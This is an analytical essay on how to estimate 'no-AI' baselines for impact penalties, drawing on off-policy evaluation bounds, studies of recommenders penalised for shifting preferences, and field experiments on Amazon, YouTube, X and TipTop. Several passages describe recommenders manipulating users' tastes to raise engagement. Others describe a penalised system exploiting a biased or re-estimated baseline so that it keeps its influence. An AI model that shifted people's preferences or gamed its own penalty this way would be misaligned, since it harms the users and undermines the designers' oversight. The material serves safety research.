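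*Micro-randomized Trials with Categorical Treatments and Binary Proximal Outcome* (2026) defines the effect of sending a message at a given moment as an average over the histories that the trial's rules produced. That average is the right quantity for deciding whether to send the next message more or less often. But a trial with more frequent messages could find a different effect for the same message, particularly as people stop noticing notifications that come too often.

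Another approach weights by a person's current state rather than their whole history. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Notifications* (2022) tested it on 128 sending policies in a simulator, where it balanced bias against variance better than either one-step or whole-history weighting. How well it works depends on what the state includes. If the state records only the past month's reminders, someone who had 300 reminders and then a month without any will be treated like someone who never had one.

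Histories with no reminders since the day of installation come closest to the baseline the designer wants, but they still differ from a world where the assistant was never deployed. These people know they have a reminder app and may wait for it to prompt them. Some live with a person who gets reminders and then reminds them too. If everyone else still has a working assistant, the designer observes how a person behaves when only their own assistant is silent.

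### Situations in which the assistant always sends

So far, the assistant has had some chance of staying silent in every situation. In many systems that chance is zero in some situations. For example, the assistant might always send a reminder to anyone who missed yesterday's dose. Chen and colleagues distinguish thin overlap, where silent cases are rare and more data help, from missing coverage, where silent cases cannot occur and more data do not help.

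*Breaking Determinism* (2025) gives online ad auctions as an everyday example of a system without randomness, since the highest bidder always wins and the company often can't afford to randomise. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (2026) gets round a similar problem in ranked lists by using the randomness in what users click. The nearest equivalent for the assistant would be reminders that nobody saw. In HeartSteps, about one suggestion a day went unseen because people had left their phones in a bag or coat pocket. But someone whose phone is in a coat pocket may be out and away from the medicine cabinet, so unseen reminders are a poor substitute for randomly withheld ones.

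Suppose that in 20% of situations the assistant sometimes sends no reminder, and in the other 80% it always sends one. In the 20%, people without a reminder take 60% of their doses. If the assistant never sent reminders, the average share of doses taken would be 0.2 × 0.6 plus 0.8 times an unknown number between 0 and 1, so it would lie between 0.12 and 0.92. Statisticians call such ranges Manski bounds, after the economist Charles Manski. The bounds require only that the outcome has a smallest and a largest possible value. Their width is the difference between those two values times the share of situations in which the assistant always sends a reminder.

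That range is for one day without a reminder. If the gaps fall independently from day to day, only 4% of two-day histories would have no reminder on either day, and the range for the second day is 0.96 wide. For the third day, it is 0.992 wide.

Ordinary importance weighting gives no warning of this. It returns 0.12, the bottom of the range, because the unseen situations add nothing to the sum, as if every dose in them were missed. If the designer had scored a missed dose as −1 and a taken one as 0, the same formula would return −0.08 on this log, which is 0.92 on the original scale. Sachdeva and colleagues prove that the error equals the part of the new policy's average outcome that would come from actions missing from the log. They also give a simple check based on the average weight, which is 1 with full coverage. Any shortfall is the probability that the new policy takes actions the logging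 policy never took. Here the weights would average 0.2.

Sachdeva and colleagues wanted to learn good policies from such logs, and they compared three remedies:

- forbid any action that the logging policy never took;
- fill in the missing outcomes, either with the worst possible value or with a regression model's prediction;
- consider only policies that rarely take unsupported actions.

The researchers tested the methods on CIFAR10, a set of labelled images, and on a credit-card fraud dataset. They built artificial logs from both, in which an action was a guessed label or a chosen feature, and set any logging probability below 0.01 to zero. As more actions had zero probability, plain importance weighting learned worse policies, and shifting the outcomes from a 0-to-1 scale to a −1-to-0 scale made its results much worse. Forbidding the zero-probability actions also did poorly. Limiting which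 policies could be learned worked well throughout. A method that combines weighting with a regression model also worked well until the researchers removed some of the model's inputs.

A designer who has to evaluate a fixed policy has fewer options. Forbidding unsupported actions would turn "never send" into "send in 80% of situations", and limiting the policies would exclude "never send" altogether. The remaining option is to fill in the missing outcomes. Assuming the worst case gives 0.12 again. Regression gives a single estimate, but nobody can check its accuracy in the 80% of situations where the logs have no cases without a reminder.

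### Narrower ranges from smoothness

Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2023), in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, take a middle course. They assume that similar situations have similar average outcomes, and they bound the unseen ones accordingly. Let m(x) be the average outcome of silence in situation x, d a measure of how far apart two situations are, and L the most that m can change per unit of distance. For an unseen situation x, the lowest possible value is

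max over seen x′ of [m(x′) − L · d(x, x′)]

and the highest is the minimum of m(x′) + L · d(x, x′). If every seen situation has an average of 0.6, every unseen one is at most 0.3 away from a seen one, and L is 0.5, then unseen averages lie within 0.15 of 0.6. The overall range becomes 0.12 + 0.8 × 0.45 = 0.48 to 0.12 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.72. Khan and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, even unlimited data would not yield a tighter range.

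They tested the method on a yeast classification dataset with 1,299 records. Each action was a guess at a record's class, and the logging policy never chose classes it rated below 5%. When they set L to 1 or 2, large samples usually contradicted the assumption, because outcomes varied more steeply than L allowed even among the seen cases. With L from 3 to 5 and samples of 10,000, the intervals contained the true value, to within 0.01, in 97% to 98% of runs.

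Their other test used an hour of visits to Yahoo's front page in May 2009. Yahoo had picked the featured article at random, so the researchers could calculate the true click rates. They discarded visits to imitate a policy that withheld weaker articles from users unlikely to click, and used the remaining 10,086 to evaluate policies that withheld them from fewer users. Estimates from a model's predictions alone were too high. With L set to 1, the smoothness ranges were 73.5% to 91.5% narrower than Manski bounds. But the policies lacked overlap for only 4.3% to 16.8% of visits, while the reminder designer has a gap of 80%, and the users in it may be much further from any observed case.

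More recent work mostly refines the same idea. *Non-overlap Average Treatment Effect Bounds* (2025) combines a point estimate where overlap holds with worst-case bounds elsewhere, and finds the result informative when the group without overlap is small relative to the effect. *A Sensitivity Approach to Causal Inference Under Limited Overlap* (2025) lists the observed cases used to extrapolate to each unseen case, so that a doctor could look at them and object. *What Makes Treatment Effects Identifiable?* (2025) goes further and recovers a single answer when only part of the population has overlap, but this requires an assumption about the shape of the data that has to hold where there are no data.

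*Counterfactual Tool Ranking under Utility, Cost, and Privilege Constraints* (2026), which compares rules for choosing software tools, shows that a log can determine the difference between two policies even when it can't determine the value of either. For example, the designer could compare "never send" with "send only in the 20% of situations where the log has some cases without a reminder". Neither policy sends reminders in the other 80%, so the outcomes there cancel out. If people in the 20% take 70% of doses with a reminder and 60% without, the difference is 0.2 × 0.1, or two percentage points. The log can't determine the difference between "never send" and the current assistant, because the assistant always sends reminders in the other 80%. *DOLCE* (2025) reviews methods that replace a policy the log doesn't cover with one it does, such as sending somewhat fewer reminders, but this doesn't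 estimate how people would behave without the assistant.

### Are wide ranges any use?

A range from 0.12 to 0.92 is arguably useless. If people take 80% of their doses with the assistant running, the reminders may have done anything from raising the rate by 68 points to lowering it by 12. A designer can't use this range in an impact penalty, and a company learns almost nothing from it about whether to keep the assistant.

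The alternative to a range is to report 0.6, the average for the seen situations, but four-fifths of that estimate would be a guess. The range shows that the reminders help on average unless people in the unseen situations would take more than 85% of their doses unaided, and a pharmacist may well be able to judge whether that is plausible. If we assume that unseen averages lie within 0.15 of 0.6, the reminders add between 8 and 32 points, so they help under that assumption, which the data alone could not establish. Khan and colleagues recommend deciding what a policy has to achieve, then asking how smooth the outcomes would have to be to guarantee it. One of their Yahoo policies was guaranteed a click rate of at least 4.5% as long as L was no more than 0.5.

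I'd side with the reply for reporting, though it doesn't make the 0.15 any more credible.

The seen cases can show that L is too small, as they did with the yeast data, but they can't show that it is large enough, because outcomes may vary more steeply in the unseen situations. The assistant also probably always sends reminders in certain situations because people tend to forget in them, so those situations differ from the seen ones. It is easier to defend the one-sided assumption that, without a reminder, people in the unseen situations do no better than people in the seen ones. Under this assumption, the range is 0.12 to 0.60, and the reminders add at least 20 points. The assumption could still be false if, for example, the assistant always sends reminders to people who asked for them, and those people are the most careful patients.

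An impact penalty also requires the designer to choose a baseline from the range, which runs from 0.12 to 0.92. Suppose the penalty is the gap between the baseline and the actual rate of 0.8. With the baseline most favourable to the assistant, the penalty is zero because 0.8 lies within the range, and the assistant can keep it at zero by never staying silent. With the least favourable baseline, 0.12, the penalty is 0.68, and the assistant can lower it by sometimes staying silent, which narrows the range.

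If the assistant skipped 2% of reminders at random in the unseen situations, 10,000 such situations would yield about 200 cases without a reminder, enough to estimate their average outcome with a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points. Skipping these reminders would do little harm in a walking app. With heart medication, a few of the 200 cases might involve people who needed the reminder, so the designer may reasonably prefer to accept the wide range of estimates.

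## A recommender penalised for shifting its users' preferences

A designer who wants to know how people's tastes would have developed without a recommender has only their clicks, all on items that the recommender chose to show them. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, use a recommender's logs to train a model of how preferences change, then run the model forward without that recommender to get a no-AI baseline. They then train a new recommender that is penalised more the further it moves users' preferences from the baseline. Their users are simulated, but the study is a rare case of an impact penalty whose baseline comes from data.

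Some companies now train recommenders to maximise engagement over a long period, and such a recommender can increase engagement by changing what people want. If football fans click more reliably than people with broad tastes, the recommender can get more clicks by turning people into football fans. Ordinary engagement figures would not reveal a problem, because the new fans do click on football.

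### A random recommender in place of none

Carroll and colleagues call their baseline natural preference shifts. Ideally, it would describe how a user's tastes would develop if she knew about everything on the platform and could choose from all of it. Nobody can collect data on such a user, so Carroll and colleagues use a random recommender instead. Its slates (the lists of items offered at each step) have the same mix of content as the whole catalogue. The recommender therefore can't select what to show, or give users the impression that the platform mostly offers one kind of content.

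A random recommender still shows users items, whereas the null action would be to show nothing. The simulated users also have to pick something from every slate, which Carroll and colleagues admit is unrealistic. They suggest adding an empty choice to each slate. On a real platform, the random slates would come from a catalogue that creators had filled with whatever the previous recommender promoted, so even a brand-new user would not see what they would have seen if that recommender had never been deployed.

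The baseline is a probability distribution over each user's preferences, which makes it similar to Armstrong and Levinstein's comparison of probabilities. Lindner and colleagues wrote in 2021 that, as far as they knew, nobody had yet built a penalty based on that idea.

### Reading preferences from clicks

The study treats each user as having an internal state, which includes their preferences and does not appear in the logs. At each step the recommender shows a slate of items, the user picks one, and the state changes depending on the old state and the slate. Statisticians call a chain of unobserved states with observable traces a hidden Markov model. An analyst who knew how the state changes could calculate the probable preferences exactly, and Carroll and colleagues judge their method against that calculation.

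Since a real analyst would not know the rules, they train a neural network. It takes the slates and choices so far and gives a probability distribution over the user's next preferences. They can't train it on real preferences, which nobody observes, so they train it to predict the next choice. That requires a choice model, meaning a formula that turns preferences into choices:

P(x | s, u) ∝ (share of slate s that consists of x) × exp(β · x·u)

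Here x·u measures how well item x matches preferences u, and β sets how consistently the person follows her tastes.

Suppose a slate is 90% cooking and 10% football, and a user picks cooking 96% of the time. Someone with no preference would pick it 90% of the time. Under the formula, the extra 6 percentage points come from the user's taste, and she would pick cooking 73% of the time from an evenly split slate. This requires β times the difference between the two matches to be about 1. But β = 1 with a difference of 1 predicts the same clicks as β = 2 with a difference of 0.5, so the analyst has to assume a value for β to estimate the strength of her preference from clicks like these.

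Carroll and colleagues argue that some such assumption is almost unavoidable, and that earlier work on preference shifts assumed far more: the full rules by which preferences change. They also deliberately gave the network a wrong choice model. Its click predictions got worse as the error in the choice model grew, so an analyst could compare candidate choice models by how well they predict clicks, though this can't separate models that predict the same clicks. They acknowledge that several beliefs about preferences can imply identical choices, in which case the true one may not be identifiable. In their experiments, restricting the shape of the beliefs was enough to recover good estimates, but they could only confirm this because they had simulated the users and knew their preferences.

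### Rolling simulated users forward

The network predicts one step ahead. To estimate preferences under a recommender that nobody has run, Carroll and colleagues repeat the prediction:

1. Give the network the history so far, which may be empty, and get its estimate of the user's next preferences.
2. Have the new recommender pick a slate.
3. Draw a choice from that slate, using the estimated preferences and the choice model.
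4. Add the slate and the choice to the history, and start again.

They do this for many simulated users and average the results. If the new recommender is the random one, the average gives the natural preference shifts. An error in an early step becomes part of the history for every later step.

The starting point determines which no-AI world the procedure describes. If it starts from a user's history to date, it estimates something like the switched-off world, where people carry on from wherever the old recommender left them. Carroll and colleagues point out that this would miss harm already done, such as a taste that has become extreme. So they add a second procedure to "turn back time". One network infers a user's initial preferences from her later choices, and another estimates how those preferences would have developed under random slates from the first day. The penalty uses this second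 estimate, which is closer to the never-deployed world. However, the procedure recovers only the initial preferences and not the rest of the user's internal state, such as what she expected to see next.

### How close the logs came to the baseline

In the simulation, tastes are points on a circle, and users start near 130 degrees. Users choose most consistently when their tastes are near 270 degrees, and somewhat consistently near 80, so a recommender gets the most engagement by moving everyone to 270. At each step, users drift towards tastes that would make the slates they expect more enjoyable. Carroll and colleagues adapted this rule from an economic model in which people partly choose their own preferences.

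Of the 10,000 logged trajectories, each ten steps long, 7,500 were used for training and the rest for checking. How hard it is to extrapolate from them depends on the logging policy, which an appendix describes as a mixture. In half of the trajectories, the policy picks at random from a set of slates that each concentrate on one kind of content. In the other half, it shows the random recommender's slate 80% of the time and one of the concentrated slates otherwise.

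So about 40% of the logged slates are exactly what the baseline recommender would have shown. If the draws are independent, 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, of the trajectories in the second half contain only such slates, which is roughly 540 of the 10,000 people. An analyst could have averaged these people's choices directly, or used importance weighting to include more of the log.

Carroll and colleagues say they designed the mixture to resemble a platform whose past recommenders were similar to the random one but not identical. That is a generous assumption for most platforms. A real recommender shows people more of what they seem to like, but neither half of the logging policy, as the appendix describes it, responds to what the user has clicked. Real logs therefore mix the effects of users' tastes with the effects of what they were shown in a way that these logs do not. The network's estimate of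 the natural shifts across 1,000 simulated users looked similar to the true shifts, but this is weak evidence about whether the method would work on logs from a recommender that never showed random slates.

### What the penalty achieved

To measure a shift, Carroll and colleagues compare how well the items a user chose suit her current preferences with how well they would have suited her baseline preferences:

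D = sum over t of E[xₜ·uₜ − xₜ·uₜ(baseline)]

The recommender's objective is engagement (the sum of xₜ·uₜ) minus a weighted D for each of two baselines, the natural shifts and the user's initial preferences. The second is a version of the starting-state baseline, and on its own it would reward a recommender for keeping people's tastes from changing. With a weight of one third on each D, the objective equals one third of the sum of the chosen items' scores under current, initial and natural preferences. The study reports that sum, without the factor of one third, as its total.

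The table shows results for two recommenders trained for long-term engagement directly on the simulated users, one with the penalty and one without. The true scores use the actual rules for how the users change, and the estimated scores use the learned model.

| Chosen items rated by | No penalty, true | No penalty, estimated | Penalty, true | Penalty, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current preferences | 7.49 | 5.58 | 5.28 | 5.42 |
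| Initial preferences | −0.08 | 1.28 | 6.21 | 5.57 |
| Natural preferences | −1.09 | 2.05 | 4.57 | 3.88 |
| Total | 6.33 | 8.91 | 16.05 | 14.87 |

Without the penalty, the recommender got the most engagement by leading people to choose things that, on balance, they would otherwise have disliked. With the penalty, its engagement fell by about 2.2 points, but its total score rose from 6.33 to 16.05. A myopic recommender, which looks only one step ahead, scored 9.69 without the penalty and 12.90 with it, so being myopic prevented only part of the shift.

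The learned model ranks the two recommenders correctly, at 8.91 and 14.87. Carroll and colleagues stress this, but note that the model is too optimistic about the unpenalised one. Their strongest practical result is that an imperfect baseline was good enough to train against in this setting. When they trained recommenders entirely on the learned model's simulated users, the penalised one scored 15.52 with the true users, almost as high as if it had trained on them, and the unpenalised one scored 3.36.

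It was much worse at measuring harm. For the unpenalised recommender, the true distance from the natural preferences is 7.49 − (−1.09) = 8.58. The estimated distance is 5.58 − 2.05 = 3.53, so the estimate misses about 59% of the shift. Of the missing 5.05 points, 1.91 come from underestimating how well the items suited people's new tastes, and 3.14 come from estimating a baseline too close to those new tastes.

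### A baseline that absorbs the AI's influence

The baseline error probably starts when the network infers people's initial preferences, because it has to infer them from choices people made while the recommender was steering them. Someone who started at 130 degrees and now picks items near 270 looks partly like someone who started nearer to 270. The network should correct for the steering, but it learned from logs in which slates varied at random and long runs of one kind of content were rare, so it had little evidence of how far sustained pressure can move people. The score for initial preferences, which doesn't involve the random recommender, errs in the same direction, at 1.28 instead of −0.08.

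Suppose a recommender has raised people's interest in football by 10 points, but the estimated baseline wrongly includes a share s of that rise, as if it would have happened without the recommender. The measured shift is then 10(1 − s), so if s is 0.6, the penalty applies to only 4 of the 10 points.

Suppose the designer re-estimates the baseline every year, starting from the previous estimate, and each new estimate absorbs 60% of the remaining gap. The measured shift falls to 1.6 points in the second year and 0.64 in the third, though people's interest in football has not changed since the first year. The stepwise inaction baseline absorbs the whole gap in one step, as it did with the open front door.

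A smaller penalty can also reverse the recommender's best policy. Suppose each point of shift adds 0.5 to its reward through engagement and subtracts 1 as a penalty. With a correct baseline, the recommender does best by not shifting people. If s is 0.6, the penalty is only 0.4 per point, so it does best by shifting people as far as it can.

The designer could multiply the penalty by 2.5 to compensate if she knew s and it were the same everywhere, but in the study s varied. The learned model estimated the penalised recommender's distance from the natural preferences at 1.54, when the true figure was 0.71. Raising the weight would have corrected the figure for the other recommender but made this overestimate worse. Estimated baselines can therefore overstate a shift as well as understate it, though absorption is the likelier error where the AI has pushed people hard in one direction.

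Changing the penalty's multiplier cannot correct a wrong baseline estimate. In the football example, people's interest is 10 now and would be 0 without the recommender, but the estimated baseline is 6. The penalty is 4 points if the recommender holds people at 10 and 6 points if it lets them drift back to 0, so the recommender does better by preserving most of the influence that the penalty was supposed to limit.

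### Would more varied logs help?

Carroll and colleagues recognise that their network has to generalise to histories that never occurred in its training data. They are hopeful that it can if the logs come from many diverse recommenders, which they think is likely in practice. They add that real people's preferences probably change in more complicated ways than their simulated users' do, and that capturing this might take a much larger and more diverse dataset.

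The reply is right that variety helps, but the variety has to extend to the baseline. If a platform had tested fifty recommenders that all maximise watch time, their logs would show how people respond to slightly more or less of the same pressure. A model would still have to extrapolate to how people behave without that pressure. Two models could make the same predictions for all fifty recommenders and different predictions for random slates. Data from a small group of users who got random slates from the day they joined would be more informative than data from another fifty variants.

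Even that group would not be enough to calculate this penalty. As with the drivers on the bridge, comparing two groups shows how common each taste is with and without the recommender, but not how many people's tastes it changed. The penalty depends on the same person's preferences with and without the recommender, so the study has to infer each user's initial preferences.

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) use an earlier theorem to show that experiments cannot identify effects of this kind beyond a single time step without added assumptions. A simulator can be built to satisfy those assumptions. For real people, they suggest that milder assumptions might sometimes give bounds on these effects.

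Their own proposal removes the recommender's incentive to shift people's preferences, without penalising the shift itself. During training, they score the recommender as if users' preferences followed a baseline path regardless of what it recommended, so it gains nothing by changing them. The path can come from simulating a policy the designer trusts, applying a rule of thumb for how preferences usually drift, or holding preferences fixed. In a simulation with ten types of user and ten types of article, all three slowed the drift in preferences by similar amounts without meaningful loss of accuracy. The trusted policy, a uniformly random recommender, did slightly better than the other two. But random recommendations also caused some drift, because the simulated users grew fonder of whatever they saw.

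This method is less sensitive to a wrong baseline than a penalty is. The incentive disappears even if the baseline is inaccurate, as long as the recommender's actions do not affect it. That condition fails if the designer keeps re-estimating the baseline from the recommender's logs, because the recommender could then raise its future scores by moving the baseline.

### Which baseline, and whether to stay near it

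Neither study measures how much real recommenders influence people. Researchers have investigated that question using data from Amazon and YouTube, but such work also needs a baseline. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) lists baselines used in social media research. The most common is probably a feed in reverse chronological order. Others are a different recommender, random recommendations and no platform at all. Each comparison measures something different. A chronological feed removes the ranking but keeps the accounts a person follows, some of which the recommender may have suggested. Removing the platform also removes friends' posts.

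For their own analysis, they assume that the AI can take a null action, which means doing nothing. They say an AI influences someone if the probabilities of how her preferences will change differ from what they would be if the AI always did nothing. They concede that doing nothing is hard to define in practice, and they advise more caution about influence in settings where it is hardest to define.

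They also show that the objective would not be safe even with a perfect baseline. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet. Without an AI assistant, he keeps the ambition but never acts on it. If the assistant motivates him to become a poet, he finds that he hates the life. Judging the assistant by the preferences Derek would have had without it rewards the assistant for pushing him into poetry and keeping him there. The 2022 recommender's total is partly protected against this because one of its three terms counts the user's current preferences.

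The same objective also penalises help that changes people for the better, which is the purpose of a tutor or a therapy chatbot. Carroll and colleagues also consider a stricter rule, under which the AI must leave preferences exactly on their natural course. In most of their examples, the only policy this rule allows is to do nothing. Their analysis assumes the designer knows the natural course. If she estimated it from logs and got the football baseline of 6, the rule would forbid the AI from doing nothing and require it to keep people's interest in football 6 points above where it would otherwise be.

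## What Amazon and YouTube users would have viewed without recommendations

Real shoppers and viewers, unlike Carroll and colleagues' simulated users, don't follow rules that an analyst can look up, so analysts have often estimated a recommender's effect by counting clicks. If 30% of a shop's product views start with a click on a recommendation, they credit the recommender with 30% of the views.

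*Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* (Sharma, Hofman and Watts, 2015) explains why this figure is probably too high. A shopper comes to Amazon for winter gloves, sees a hat recommended beside them and clicks on it. But people who buy gloves often want other winter clothing, so without the link she might have searched for a hat and reached the same page. Amazon recommends items that the same customers tend to buy, so this must happen often. The better a recommender is at predicting what people already want, the more a count of clicks overstates its effect.

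### Sudden rushes to one product

The baseline here is the number of views the hat would get if the gloves page did not link to it. Sharma and colleagues divide clicks on the link into causal clicks, by people who would not otherwise have seen the hat, and convenience clicks, by people who would have found it anyway:

r = ρ(v − v′) + σv′

The number of clicks from the gloves page to the hat is r, and the number of visits to the gloves page is v. People who might have gone on to the hat without the link make v′ of those visits, and they would have done so at the rate σ. The other visitors click because of the link, at the rate ρ. Ordinary logs record r and v but not v′, so ρ is not identifiable from them.

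We can find ρ from a sudden rush of visitors if it brings more people who want gloves but no more who want hats. Then v rises, v′ stays the same, and the recommendation caused all the extra clicks, so ρ is the rise in r divided by the rise in v.

Say the gloves page normally gets 100 visits a day, and 12 of those visitors click through to the hat. One day a celebrity wears the gloves, the page gets 1,100 visits, and 42 people click through. The extra 1,000 visits brought 30 extra clicks, so ρ is 3%. So on an ordinary day, the link caused at most three of the 12 clicks, and at least nine people would have reached the hat anyway.

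Many rushes don't meet the condition. When the writer George Saunders promoted a new book on television in January 2013, some viewers probably became curious about his earlier books too, and Amazon recommended those on the new book's page. Sharma and colleagues therefore keep only the rushes during which direct visits to the recommended products, through search or browsing, barely changed.

Their data came from people who had installed Microsoft's Bing Toolbar and agreed to share their browsing history. Between September 2013 and May 2014, 2.1 million of them made 23.4 million visits to 1.38 million Amazon products. Amazon's web addresses contained a code for how the visitor had arrived, which let the researchers separate direct visits from clicks on recommendations. They defined a shock as a day when a product had at least ten different visitors and its traffic was at least five times its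 median, the previous day's traffic and the previous week's daily average. In 4,314 of the 4,774 shocks they found, direct visits to the recommended products had varied by no more than 30% of the size of the jump.

The causal click rate was about 3%, which implies that recommendations caused only about 25% of the clicks on them. In the other 75% of cases, users would have viewed the product anyway. Clicks on recommendations made up about 30% of Amazon's product views, so if the same share holds for all of them, recommendations caused roughly 8% of views. Sharma and colleagues compare this with an experiment on a Latin American shopping site, which randomly chose which of 600,000 users would see recommendations for a month. Recommendations raised page views per user by 5% to 9%. The agreement is encouraging, but the two sites had different customers and different recommenders.

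Sharma and colleagues call the 25% an upper bound because they assume that no visitor before the shock would have found the recommended product without the recommendation. A weakness in the flatness test also pushes the estimate up. Some people who came for the gloves may also have wanted a hat and clicked the link instead of searching. Direct visits to the hat would then stay flat even though demand for it had risen, and the method would count those convenience clicks as caused by the recommendation.

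But the bound also assumes that ordinary visitors respond to links the same way as people who arrive in a surge. Someone who comes for a book they saw on television may look at it and leave. In the gloves example, 12% of ordinary visitors and 3% of the extra visitors clicked on the hat, and the method attributes the whole difference to convenience. If ordinary visitors are more willing to browse, and 6% of them click through to a hat they would never have found otherwise, the link caused half of their clicks. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that, strictly, their estimate applies only to people who respond to shocks. They found that these visitors were somewhat more likely than usual to have a strong interest in the product's category, but that doesn't show how willing they were to browse.

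The method can be used only for products that have a rush, which are fewer than 1% of those in the data, and whose recommended items don't become popular at the same time. The flatness rule favours products whose recommended items attract little interest, which lowers the estimated click rate. Ebooks were over-represented among the shocks. The study covered only the lists headed "Customers who bought this also bought", which are the same for everyone who opens a page, so personalised recommendations may have a different effect.

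The study also estimates the effect of removing recommendations from one page while the rest of Amazon keeps them. Sharma and colleagues expect the effect of removing them all to be smaller, because customers would learn to search harder. That is plausible if Amazon switched its recommendations off. But if Amazon had never had them, a shopper might not search for the hat at all, because she may know the brand only from a recommendation she saw last winter. The study uses direct visits to measure demand that doesn't depend on the recommender, but these include visits by people like her, and the logs don't show how many.

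### Bots that replay a viewer's history

Research on YouTube has focused on whether its recommendations lead people towards extreme politics. In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) argue that earlier studies lacked a proper comparison. Some researchers recorded what people watched but not what YouTube recommended to them, while others used automated accounts, or bots, that recorded the recommendations but had no tastes of their own.

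Their solution was to give bots the viewing histories of real people. The histories came from a panel of 87,988 Americans whose desktop browsing the Nielsen company had recorded between October 2021 and December 2022. Hosseinmardi and colleagues picked 125 histories of 120 videos each, of which 32 were centrist and 93 included far-right content. Four bots, each logged in to its own account, watched the first 60 videos of a history, so YouTube had the same information about all four. Then they diverged:

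- The control bot watched the person's remaining 60 videos.
- The "up next" bot always took the first video in the sidebar.
- The "random sidebar" bot took one of the top 30 sidebar videos at random.
- The "random homepage" bot took one of the top 15 homepage videos at random.

With repeats, this produced 1,304 sequences of videos. Each video received a partisanship score based on its channel. Zero was the centre, the standard deviation was 0.08, and scores above 0.16 counted as far right.

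On average, the bots that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos than the control bots. The gap was small for centrists and widened with the number of far-right videos in the history. In a regression, each far-right video among the first 60 added 0.002 to 0.003 to the gap, so 30 of them would add roughly one standard deviation, but the regression explained only 3% to 7% of the variation. Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that what people watch mostly reflects their own preferences, and that the recommender, if anything, has a moderating effect.

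In a second experiment, bots with a far-right history switched to a centrist's viewing path. Far-right videos disappeared from the sidebar after the bots had watched 30 to 40 videos, but a few still appeared on the homepage after 90. This shows how quickly the software adapts to a changed viewer, but not how long a person's tastes take to change.

Hosseinmardi and colleagues list several limitations of their study. YouTube changed its algorithm in 2019, so the findings don't cover earlier years. The panel includes only desktop viewing, and giving each channel a single score hides differences between its videos. The bots went through months of viewing in two or three days. The researchers don't think this changed YouTube's responses much, but they can't rule it out.

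### Was the recorded path free of the recommender?

The study defines a user's preference as the score of the recorded path minus the score of the path that follows recommendations. But people made the recorded paths on YouTube with recommendations on the screen, so the control bot shows how a person behaves with the recommender. The other bots show what the recommender does without the person. A no-AI baseline requires the person's behavior without the recommender, which none of the bots shows.

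A viewer's recorded path might score 0.12, while the bots that follow recommendations score 0.08. If she would have watched videos averaging 0.15 without recommendations, the recommender moderated her viewing. If she would have averaged 0.05, it moved her to the right, perhaps because she picked the most partisan videos it offered. The bots would produce the same data in both cases, so that data cannot determine her score without recommendations.

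The bots provide good evidence that YouTube's choice of the next video did not, by itself, lead passive viewers to extremes after 2019. But attributing the rest of a person's viewing to her own preferences requires assuming that YouTube did not shape those preferences. Hosseinmardi and colleagues cite studies in which people's consumption of radical videos did not grow over time and closely matched what they consumed elsewhere online. This makes the assumption more plausible, but many of those other sites have recommenders too.

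Even small changes to recommendations can alter what people do later. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a field experiment on a platform that shows the average user about 400 videos a day. A campaign changed the ranking of at most one in 400 recommendations. Total usage rose by about 2% that week, night-time usage rose by nearly 15%, and engagement stayed higher for several weeks. The platform was not YouTube, but the result makes it hard to believe that 120 videos watched on YouTube would have been the same without YouTube's past recommendations.

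One way to include people's choices is to give them different recommendations and let them pick. In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, researchers offered participants four videos at a time, either mostly from one side of politics or evenly balanced, and let them watch up to five in a session. The choice of recommender made little difference to polarisation. However, the experiment compared two recommenders rather than comparing one with no recommender, and years on YouTube may already have influenced participants' tastes.

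An experiment on X shows that a recommender's influence can persist after people stop using it. In 2023, X let users choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one, which showed posts only from accounts they followed. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned 4,965 active American users to one feed or the other for about seven weeks. Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one made users' opinions on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations more conservative, but switching the other way had no detectable effect on users' politics.

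The algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, and after switching it off, people kept following accounts they had found through it. After the experiment, the chronological feeds of people assigned to the algorithm contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had stayed on the chronological feed. A chronological feed is therefore a poor baseline for someone who has already used the algorithm, and an analyst with only the second result might wrongly conclude that the algorithm had never influenced anyone's politics.

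The results may also differ because the people who began on the chronological feed had chosen it and may be unlike other users in ways that affect how they respond. Gauthier and colleagues found the same pattern after adjusting for age, education and other recorded characteristics, but they acknowledge that unrecorded traits could still contribute.

### One user without the ranking, or all of them

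The largest of these experiments took place on an Indian video and image-sharing platform with about 200 million users, which Kalra (2025) calls TipTop in *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*. From February to December 2023, Kalra replaced personalised recommendations with random posts for 1% of users, about two million people. In the first month, these users on average spent 35% less time on the platform and viewed 27% fewer posts that were abusive or hostile towards minorities.

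This is close to Carroll and colleagues' random recommender, but with real people. The recommender was still running, though. TipTop's software describes each user's tastes with a list of numbers, and the experiment replaced that list with random numbers centred on the average user's values. The random feed was therefore roughly what the system would have shown an average person.

Creators also kept making posts for the other 99% of users, whose feeds still came from the algorithm. Kalra sees this as an advantage because it limits spillovers that could distort the comparison. But it means that the 27% describes what happens when one person loses personalised ranking while almost everyone else keeps it. If TipTop dropped personalised ranking for everyone, creators would no longer gain by making what the algorithm promotes, and they might make more hostile posts or fewer. Kalra roughly estimates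 that extending the change to the whole platform would cost TipTop 4 million rupees in advertising revenue in the first month. That estimate also assumes that everyone would react like the 1%.

Users who had seen the most hostile content reduced their time on TipTop the most, and they reported spending more time on other apps. If every platform dropped its recommender, they would have fewer alternatives.

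Models that predict the effect of removing a recommender have the same difficulty. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) uses Netflix viewing data to estimate that engagement would fall by 12% if the company ranked titles by popularity instead. But a title's popularity partly reflects how often Netflix has recommended it, and Netflix might have commissioned different shows if it had never had a recommender.

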